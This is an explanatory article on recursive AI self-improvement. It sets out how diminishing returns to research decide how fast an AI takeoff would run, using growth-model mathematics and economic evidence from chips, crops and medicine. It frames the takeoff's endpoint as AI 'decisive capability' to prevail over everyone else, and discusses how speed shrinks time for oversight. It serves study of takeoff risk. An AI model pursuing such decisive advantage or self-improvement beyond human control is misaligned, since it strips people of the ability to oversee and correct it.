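# Diminishing returns to AI self-improvement and scientific research, and the speed of an AI takeoff

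## What the question is and where it came from

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems contribute to the research that makes their successors better. A company may have a model write code for the next model, run experiments on training methods or sort training data. If the next model is better at this work, it takes on more of it. The term does not imply that AI does all of the research, or that progress accelerates. Takeoff is the period between AI that matches human researchers and AI of decisive capability, meaning that the AI, or whoever directs it, could prevail over everyone else combined. How long a takeoff would last depends largely on how quickly AI research gets harder as AI gets better. Progress slows if each improvement makes the next one much harder to find, but if the difficulty rises slowly, each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

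Other technologies also have this kind of feedback. Engineers, for example, use better computer chips to run better tools for designing chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI differs in how much of the work it could take over, since every advance would then speed up a growing share of the research. They also distinguish hardware improvements, which have to wait years for factories and data centres, from software improvements (better algorithms, code and training data), which a company can use in its own research almost at once. Most of the recent debate therefore concerns software alone and assumes that the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

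### Good's argument and its missing premise

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, gave the idea its classic form. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined people first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they would then build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it work on a successor that was bigger and much cheaper for its size. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than it ever had. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

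The better-known version came three years later in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the argument relies on repetition, with the machine designing a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on.

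Good's premises support the claim that the machine could improve on human designs, but not that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion also needs a premise about how the difficulty of each new design compares with the ability gained from the last. Suppose that a machine takes a year to design a successor that does research twice as fast. Good's premises allow progress to then speed up, hold steady or slow down, depending on how much more work each further improvement of the same size requires. If each requires one and a half times as much work as the last, the successor finishes the next one in nine months, and its own successor needs less than seven. If the work doubles each time, every step takes a year. If it triples, the second step takes eighteen months and the third twenty-seven, so progress slows even though every machine in the series is better than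 its maker.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms. It argues that even fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion, because ideas may become harder to find or some scarce input may limit the feedback loop.

Good did consider one way he could be wrong. In the 1962 essay he wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it does not, and in a note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would run into insuperable problems of organisation. The editor of the volume added that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time over them. The editor's remark comes closer to the gap in Good's argument than the ceiling does, because self-improvement can slow down far below any ceiling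 if the work gets harder quickly enough. If there is a ceiling but it is high, self-improvement can still accelerate for a long time before reaching it.

### The quantities involved

To measure the missing premise, researchers need units for the inputs and outputs of AI research. The main material input is computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into the run that produces a finished model; for notable models it has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues. Experimental compute goes into trying out research ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not feed directly into a released model, and about 10 per cent to final training runs.

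Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained model, whether it is answering customers or doing research. Chan and colleagues use it to estimate how large an artificial research staff could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model would need about as much compute to run as present models do.

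Better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of performance, so it doubles when half as much is needed. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms brought a 700-fold reduction in the computing power needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer with ten times the chips and three times the efficiency has thirty times the effective compute.

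More efficient training lets a company train a more capable model on its existing chips, while greater efficiency in running models lets it run more copies of a model it already has. Chan and colleagues regard the exchange rate between the two as unknown, but the growth models need it to convert better software into a number of researchers.

Capability itself is harder to measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, instead uses a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50 per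 cent time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled human two hours, so the figure measures how hard a task the model can manage and does not measure dependable performance. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons at first doubled roughly every seven months and have doubled about every three months since 2024.

### Three effects that share a name

People who say that AI research has diminishing returns may have any of three effects in mind.

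Most often they mean that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones for later, which Ord calls "fishing-out". Suppose, to adapt an example from Cunningham and colleagues, that the code that runs a model on its chips already reaches 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency. Further work can then at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot, so the effect need not be equally strong everywhere.

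Two hundred researchers working at the same time make less than twice the progress of one hundred, because they partly repeat each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes". It could matter a great deal for AI, because a company might add millions of copies of one model at once. A researcher who thinks twice as fast causes no such loss, so for the same total amount of thinking, fewer, faster AI workers could make more progress than many slower ones.

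The remaining effect is how capability rises with effective compute. Across many orders of magnitude, ECI scores have risen by roughly equal amounts each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor. The slope that Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data implies that 15 more points require about ten times the effective compute, and the next 15 points ten times as much again. ECI points are arbitrary units, so this slope alone doesn't show whether returns diminish steeply. If 15 points made a model a hundred times more useful in research, that gain would far exceed the tenfold increase in compute. If they made it only twice as useful, the compute requirement would greatly weaken the loop.

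These effects occur at different points in one feedback loop. Additional AI researchers lose some of their value to duplication, and their combined effort produces smaller gains in algorithmic efficiency as the easy ideas run out. Those gains raise effective compute, which increases capability by some amount, and that increase determines how much research the next generation can do. Evidence about one link is therefore weak evidence about the others. Scores can level off as computing power grows even if researchers are not running out of ideas, and a field that is running out of ideas may still be able to use additional researchers well. The growth equation that economists use has one exponent for duplication and another for the depletion of ideas.

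Chan and colleagues name three obstacles to self-improvement besides diminishing returns: limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as long training runs. Any of these could stall self-improvement while good ideas were still plentiful.

### Where a takeoff begins and ends

Authors define the start and end of a takeoff differently. Some date the start from the automation of AI research alone. Cunningham and colleagues consider research and development automatable once AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers. Others date the start from AI that matches people in all domains, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI. AI research is mostly digital and its results are often easy to check, so AI may well master it earlier than, say, laboratory biology. In that case,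 a takeoff measured from the narrower milestone would be longer.

The endpoint of a takeoff is also unsettled. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) describes an intelligence explosion as leading from human-level AI to "vastly superhuman" AI, which is measured against people. Decisive capability, another possible endpoint, is measured against rivals. A vastly superhuman system has no decisive advantage if its competitors are just as good, while a system only somewhat better than human experts might have one if only its owner could run it in enormous numbers.

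Other terms describe the course of progress rather than its endpoints. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Two people can therefore expect the same events and disagree only about whether to call them an intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone.

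### From Good to the growth models

The idea of a threshold is older than Good's paper. As Muehlhauser (2012) points out, John von Neumann suggested in 1949 that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while larger ones could build more complex machines in a process that might become explosive. From the 1980s, a few computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff, wrote equations for the speed of such a process, but their work remained little known.

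The dispute over speed took its modern shape in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities. Yudkowsky, who had popularised the term recursive self-improvement, thought this likely. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many inventors building on each other's technologies over decades or centuries. Nick Bostrom brought the question to a wider public in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he weighed the effort spent on improving a system against how hard the system is to improve.

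By then, economists had spent decades on a related problem: why it seems to take ever more research to keep an economy growing. In 1995 Charles Jones published a growth model in which ideas become harder to find, and in 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out when automation by AI could make growth accelerate or explode. Later authors have adapted these models to AI research itself. Unlike the earlier debate, the adapted models turn the premise missing from Good's argument into quantities that one can try to estimate. The estimates have since become more pressing, because METR judged in November 2026, in an assessment that Anthropic commissioned, that the company's benchmark scores had improved in one year by as much as they would earlier have improved in two. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treats this assessment sceptically.

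### Why the speed matters

Faster progress would bring the benefits of AI, such as new medical treatments, sooner. It would also leave less time to test each system, write rules for it and respond when something goes wrong. Ord argues that if capabilities rise more between releases, society loses the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do before it has to deal with very powerful ones.

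Faster AI progress would also make a lead more valuable. If progress ran ten times as fast, a developer three months behind its rival would be behind by two and a half years of progress at the present rate. Cunningham and colleagues think small differences in technical skill could grow into large differences in power this way.

AI would speed up some defences as well. It could assist with safety research, and in computer security Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one recipient at a time. Laws and institutions are also slow, and can take years to set up. In a takeoff of a few months, a government would therefore have to rely on whatever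 it had already prepared, while in one of ten years it could wait for evidence and correct its mistakes.

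## How diminishing returns decide whether self-improvement speeds up or fades

Most models of recursive self-improvement start from the central equation of Charles Jones's 1995 growth model. For AI it reads:

rate of improvement of A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and the left-hand side is its gain per unit of time. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments. Some versions, including Ord's in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also multiply the right-hand side by a constant for the productivity of each researcher. This constant affects how fast progress happens, but not whether it speeds up or slows down.

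The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication of effort. Doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement when λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 when λ = 0.5.

The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed research staff raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is one, the same staff adds the same absolute amount every year, so the percentage gain shrinks as the total grows. If β is above one, even the absolute amount shrinks. For any β above zero, each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last, and a fixed staff needs 2^β times as long to achieve it.

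### Research by humans alone

Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of efficiency, R^λ / A^β. As A rises, the growth rate falls unless research effort rises enough to compensate. If λ and β both equal one, a laboratory that wants to double its efficiency every year has to double its research effort every year too. If it starts with 1,000 researchers and effort consists only of people, it needs about a million after ten years. With β = 2, it would have to quadruple its staff every year.

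In models of this kind, which economists call semi-endogenous, population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) explains. The share of resources a society puts into research mainly affects its level of output. Moving more people into research boosts growth temporarily, but a society can't keep doing so forever.

Growth stays steady when λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. This ratio is r, the returns to research. Under steady growth, cumulative research effort grows at the same rate as current effort, so r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency one and a half times, which multiplies it by about 2.8. Researchers can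 also use the ratio to estimate r from past growth rates. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual inference that r is above one if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research put into them.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives several reasons why each doubling of effort might produce the same number of doublings of efficiency. A good idea in software tends to improve efficiency by some percentage, whatever the starting level. If a field has many separate problems that vary in difficulty by orders of magnitude, researchers who solve the easy ones first will have to keep multiplying their effort to maintain the pace. The costs of solar panels and transistors have also fallen by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of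 cumulative production, over several decades. This cost evidence concerns production more than research, and Forethought counts the form of the equation among the assumptions most likely to overturn its analysis if wrong. Caution is also warranted because, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

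### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how little computing power it takes to run an AI researcher, each doubling of A lets the company run twice as many researchers. Research effort R is then proportional to A, and we can put A in its place:

rate of improvement of A ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by A again gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger. If λ is smaller than β, r is below one and growth slows as efficiency rises. If they are equal, r is one and growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. If λ is larger, r is above one and each doubling takes less time than the last.

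*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI workers. Human laboratories hire from a population that grows slowly, but an AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips grows whenever its research reduces the computing power each AI needs. Without such gains, the workforce would stay the same size, and the equation would again rule out lasting exponential growth.

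Ideas can get harder to find in all three cases. When each machine designs a successor that works twice as fast, as in the example used against Good's argument, progress speeds up if every step needs one and a half times as much work as the last and slows down if it needs three times as much. β is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, both above zero. Diminishing returns to AI research therefore aren't enough to show that self-improvement will fade. If the workforce grows in step with efficiency and extra workers don't duplicate each other's work, self-improvement fades only when each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much work as the last.

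Some papers on this subject use r for the ratio λ/β, but *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 under the first definition and 1.5 under the second. The threshold between speeding up and fading is one under both definitions, but other values of r are not comparable.

### A worked example

With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table covers ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain, and assumes that the first takes three months. The figures illustrate the equation and are not forecasts.

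| r | β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 1.35 | 3.6 years | 13.4 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

Small differences in r matter much more in the long run than at first. In the first year, efficiency doubles nearly three times at r = 0.7 and nearly five times at r = 1.2. With noisy data, these two paths might be hard to tell apart, but reaching the tenth doubling takes more than eight times as long at r = 0.7 as at r = 1.2.

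Progress that fades can still be fast for a while if it starts fast. Forethought considers a case where efficiency first doubles in one month because a large AI workforce has just become available. Even at r = 0.7, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in a little under a year before progress slowed further.

Exactly exponential growth looks unlikely, since it requires λ and β to be equal. It could still happen if governments and companies put up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removed them when it seemed too slow, much as many governments tightened and relaxed restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

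When r is above 1, the equation eventually gives an infinite result. At r = 2, this happens after about 10.2 months, shortly after the tenth doubling. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and takes the infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then. He also shows that growth could approach infinity only if the rounds of improvement kept getting shorter without limit.

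Two estimates with the same r can imply different speeds, because r shows only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between λ and β determines how strongly. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is again 2, but each doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the last, compared with 71 per cent in the table. The ten doublings then take about fifteen and a half months rather than ten.

### Adding up the feedback loops

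Better algorithms affect research through several steps, some of which may be weak, so research effort may not rise in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, as assumed so far. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general rule in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. The rule is to multiply the elasticities along each path by which efficiency affects its own rate of improvement, then add the results. Progress accelerates if the total is above one and slows if it is below one, provided that nothing from outside, such as more staff or chips, adds to the growth.

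Past improvements directly make new ones easier or harder to find, and in Jones's equation the elasticity of this path is 1 − β. Another path is what Cunningham and colleagues call the core feedback loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI speeds up research. If a one per cent rise in efficiency adds one per cent to research effort, this loop adds λ to the elasticity. The total is then 1 − β + λ, which is above one exactly when λ is larger than β, so the earlier threshold is a special case of the general rule.

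This invented example shows how the loops combine. With β = 0.6, the direct path contributes 0.4. Suppose that one per cent more efficiency makes AI half a per cent more capable, and that one per cent more capability makes algorithms improve one per cent faster. The core loop then contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the total of 0.9 means that progress fades. If better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need, and this third path contributed 0.2, the total would rise to 1.1 and progress would accelerate, although none of the paths could cause this by itself.

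The same condition can be written as a product of three numbers that must exceed one: the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, the response of research effort to capability, and r. An r above one is not enough on its own. If r is 1.5 but a one per cent gain in efficiency adds only half a per cent to research effort, the product is 0.75 and progress slows. Research effort could respond this weakly if people still did much of the work, or if more AI researchers had to share a fixed amount of experimental compute. Chan and colleagues therefore count only growth in research labour when they define r for a loop that runs on software alone. A figure based on all research spending would be higher, because it would include the benefit of equipment that the loop doesn't provide.

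Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who helped develop the general rule, discuss its weak points in a short note for METR. They consider the effect of more capable AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress to be the most uncertain relationship in the model. Researchers would have to measure this effect to know whether it is as large as the equation requires for self-improvement to speed up.

Adding up paths works when efficiency is the only quantity that accumulates. But more capable AI may also earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such economic loops with technological ones, including loops between different fields of research. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing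 returns. The test uses the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix of the elasticities, which measures how strongly the quantities reinforce one another as a group. The threshold is again one. Models that hold the chips fixed leave out the growth that comes from buying more of them, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls these models conservative in that respect.

### Why the unit of measurement matters

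Whether returns look diminishing can depend on the scale, even when the models and their computing power are the same. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, so a chart of scores against effective compute flattens quickly. If the horizontal axis is marked in tenfold increases instead, the same points lie on a straight line. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the score. Capability in that sense rises with roughly the 6.5th power of effective compute, so its curve bends sharply upwards.

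The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the result for the whole loop. Suppose that the 15 points gained from ten times the efficiency made AI models worth four times as much research effort, a figure chosen only for illustration. The elasticity of effort with respect to efficiency would then be about 0.6. If we define capability as proportional to effective compute, the step from efficiency to capability has an elasticity of 1, and the step from capability to research effort has an elasticity of 0.6. With the exponential definition, they are 6.5 and about 0.093. The product is 0.6 either way, so r would have to exceed about 1.7 for progress to accelerate.

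The returns to research, r, also depend on how software quality is measured. If quality were defined as the square of algorithmic efficiency, each doubling of efficiency would count as two doublings of quality, and an r of 0.7 would become 1.4 with no change in the research itself. But research effort would then rise only with the square root of quality, and multiplying 1.4 by that exponent of one half gives 0.7 again. The rule that r must exceed one therefore holds only if quality is measured so that research effort rises in proportion to it.

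Gains in the efficiency of running AI make AI researchers more numerous, so it is natural to assume that research effort rises in proportion. This is less clear for gains in training efficiency, which make the researchers more capable instead. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in this case too, but call it potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, so comparing them with 1 relies on this assumption.

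Forethought handles this problem by defining a doubling of software as any improvement that raises the AI's total cognitive output as much as doubling its efficiency would. This definition makes the mathematics consistent, but researchers still have to find out how much cognitive output a more capable model adds.

Ord points out that because A is defined as efficiency, the model describes AI researchers becoming cheaper and more numerous but no cleverer, which is a "labour explosion" and not strictly an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, and presumably would where that brought more progress.

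### Accelerations that end

The exponents λ and β may change as AI improves. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below one eventually because progress must run into computational and physical limits, but they are unsure how far away those limits are. At the limits, r would be zero, since more research could not improve the software.

Acceleration could also end well before any such limit if AI is good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for the result when training involves two necessary processes and AI research speeds up only the second. Suppose each process initially uses half of the computing power. If AI makes the second process ten times as efficient, training takes 55 per cent of the original computing power. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, training still takes just over 50 per cent. Overall efficiency can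 never quite double unless AI also improves the first process.

Such a spurt could still save a lot of time. In the earlier example, the first doubling takes three months. If r is 2 for the first five doublings and then drops to 0.7, with no sudden jump in the growth rate, the first five take about eight and a half months and the next five a little over seven. Progress slows throughout the last five doublings, but efficiency still reaches 1,024 times its starting level in under 16 months, compared with 13.4 years if r had been 0.7 from the beginning.

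## Evidence that discoveries get harder across science and industry

Chipmaking, farming and medicine have much longer records of research spending and results than AI does, so economists have looked there for signs that ideas get harder to find. The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), reports that research effort has risen a lot in almost every area it examined, while the progress each researcher makes has fallen sharply. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion, including the philosopher David Thorstad, cite this finding. But the same data imply very different returns to research (r) in different fields. For computer chips, r is about five, far above the threshold of one, while for the US economy as a whole it is about a third.

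### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 people raise crop yields by two per cent a year, and a generation later it takes 200 people to achieve the same growth, research productivity has halved. Many economic models assume research productivity stays constant, which is the case where β is zero.

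They measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of university-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This measure includes spending on equipment, and it gives less weight to less able researchers if they earn less.

The study covers both single products and the whole economy because looking at either alone could mislead. Research on every existing product might have diminishing returns, yet overall growth might get no harder to achieve because people keep inventing new products. Or the economy might need more researchers only because it makes more products, while the number working on each stays the same.

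### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35 per cent a year, a regularity known as Moore's law. In a working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate the industry's research effort from the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment. They find that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 per cent a year, while progress did not speed up. Under other assumptions about which spending to include, the increase was between 8-fold and 26-fold.

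Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat in the United States roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Between 1969 and 2009, research on better corn seed rose 23-fold, while corn yields grew more slowly at the end than at the start, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. If research on protecting corn from pests and weeds is included, research effort rose only about fivefold and productivity fell by a factor of 12. Of the four crops, only cotton had a rise in research productivity by this wider measure, and the rise was slight.

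In medicine, drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year showed little trend for most of that time. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and compared them with the number of published clinical trials. Years of life saved per trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. This ratio had risen in the decade before 1985, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder.

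Bloom and colleagues also checked whether these fields were typical by looking at publicly traded US companies. They used growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per worker as indirect signs of new ideas. Averaged over their samples, research productivity fell by about nine per cent a year. At that rate, a company needs 15 times as many researchers as it did 30 years earlier to grow just as fast.

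For the US economy, they measured progress by total factor productivity, the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour or capital. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, but total factor productivity has not grown any faster, and recently it has grown more slowly. They calculate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate. The blog Nintil reports that a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund applied the method outside the United States and also found a decline in research productivity.

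### What the figures imply for r

Research productivity can fall even in a field where r is well above one. Under steady growth, r is the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is above one whenever output grows faster than effort, even if the field needs ever more researchers. The table gives this ratio for each case where Bloom and colleagues measure output as a growth rate. Growth in yields and sales is calculated from their published estimates of β. The crop figures include research on crop protection.

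| Case | Output growth, % a year | Growth in research effort, % a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 35 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Company sales, over three decades | 10 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| Cotton yields, 1969–2009 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 0.35 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 0.23 |

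Counting only seed research, all four crops have ratios between about 0.15 and 0.23. Medicine has no comparable ratio, because Bloom and colleagues measure its output in drugs approved or years of life saved rather than as a percentage growth rate. Life expectancy in the United States has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, which is linear rather than exponential growth.

The ratio is too high where growth slowed over the period. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating β from the fall in research productivity. If there is no duplication of effort, r is 1/β, which is about 0.3 for the economy, 0.2 for corn, 0.9 for company sales and still about 5 for chips. Company sales are the weakest measure of ideas in the table, since they can grow for many other reasons, and the sample leaves out decades in which a company shrank.

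Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues attribute this to the rapid expansion of chip research, which used up the easier ideas sooner. They suggest that demand for better chips is strong enough to justify the growing cost. Another measure, β, compares the fall in productivity with the progress made. It is only 0.2 for chips, against 3.4 for the economy, which gives chips the mildest diminishing returns of any case in the table except cotton.

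Cunningham and colleagues cite the same study for an elasticity well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This is consistent with a ratio of five for chips, because their elasticity is 1 − β, which excludes workforce growth. For chips it is 0.8, but the total would be 1.8 if the workforce grew in step with the technology and λ were one.

Five may be too high, partly because chip engineers also benefited from faster computers and from advances in other fields, such as materials science. Bloom and colleagues note that such outside help raises measured research productivity. The ratio also depends on the unit. Halving the width of transistors quadruples the number that fit on a chip of fixed size, so width shrinks only half as fast, in percentage terms, as the number grows. Measured by width, the ratio would be about 2.6. The threshold of one also requires research effort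 to rise in proportion to the number of transistors on a chip, which no one would assume.

AI research seems closer to chipmaking than to farming, because chips and algorithms have both improved by orders of magnitude and attracted fast-growing investment. But for decades chipmakers could rely mainly on shrinking transistors, and AI researchers have no obvious equivalent. Rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency don't show that AI research has a high r, because a fast-improving technology can still have a low r if research effort has grown even faster.

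### Why discoveries might get harder

The simplest explanation is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries, as when a corn breeder has crossed the most promising varieties.

Another is the burden of knowledge, the economist Benjamin Jones's idea that as a field accumulates discoveries, each new researcher has to learn more before adding to them. In a 2009 paper that Bloom and colleagues summarise, he found that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams had grown, which fits his explanation. People who study longer have less of their career left for research, and people who specialise more narrowly need more colleagues to cover the same problem. Each new idea could then take more research effort even if the ideas themselves were no harder to find.

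The expansion of research may also have drawn in less able people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of US researchers fell by about 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017, as the share of the labour force in research tripled. They infer this from the fact that people who leave research for other work had been earning less than the researchers who stay, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession are less able than average. The estimate relies on a model of how people choose their education and jobs, and on pay being a good guide to ability.

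Bloom and colleagues already adjust for researchers' ability by dividing research spending by the average wage of graduates. But if graduates' average ability fell as more people went to university, this adjustment is too small and research effort rose by less than they report. They got similar results when they divided spending by income per person instead.

The loss that Ekerdt and Wu describe is temporary, because average ability stops falling once the share of people in research stops rising. When they separate this loss from permanent diminishing returns, predicted long-run growth is 1.85 times as high. Long-run growth is proportional to r in their model, so the same correction would raise r for the US economy from 0.35 to about 0.65, which is still below one.

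In a supplement, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) also look at patents. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s earned about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. The gap barely changes when they also allow for the type of technology and the number of co-inventors. They caution that the burden of knowledge could explain part of the gap, if experience now adds less to an inventor's productivity than it used to.

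### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to measure how disruptive papers and patents were, and reported that both had become less disruptive over the decades. Their measure, the CD index, is based on whether later work that cites a paper also cites the paper's own sources. If later authors cite only the new paper, it has replaced the earlier work and scores close to one, and it scores lower if they also cite its sources.

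This index gives the highest possible score to any paper that has been cited but has no recorded references, because no later paper can be counted as citing its sources. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) argues that such papers and patents drove the decline and that many were database errors. Accounting for missing references eliminates the decline for scientific papers and reduces it for patents.

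*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the original finding. It keeps the works without references but adds a statistical control for them, and still finds a decline. The dispute is hard to settle because this result is very sensitive to how well the control works. In its estimates, a paper without recorded references scores 0.69 higher on disruptiveness than other papers, while papers from 1969 score only about 0.013 lower than those from the start of the period, in the 1940s. A fall of two percentage points in the share of papers without references would be enough to produce a drop of that size.

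Even a real decline in disruptiveness would be weak evidence about r. The CD index measures how new work relates to old work, not how much improvement a given amount of research produces. Engineers improved chips for decades by building on each other's methods, a kind of progress that scores low on the index.

### Objections to the evidence

Some economists accept that growth per researcher has fallen but deny that this is because ideas have become harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents from a given amount of research than they used to. Firms with faster growth in patents still have faster growth in labour productivity, and the strength of this relationship has been fairly steady. The decline has been in the growth that patents don't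 account for.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because a company can split one invention into several patents or file patents mainly to deter competitors. Fort and colleagues partly addressed this in an earlier version of the study, released through the US Census Bureau, which found little evidence of a long-term decline in high-quality patents. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell.

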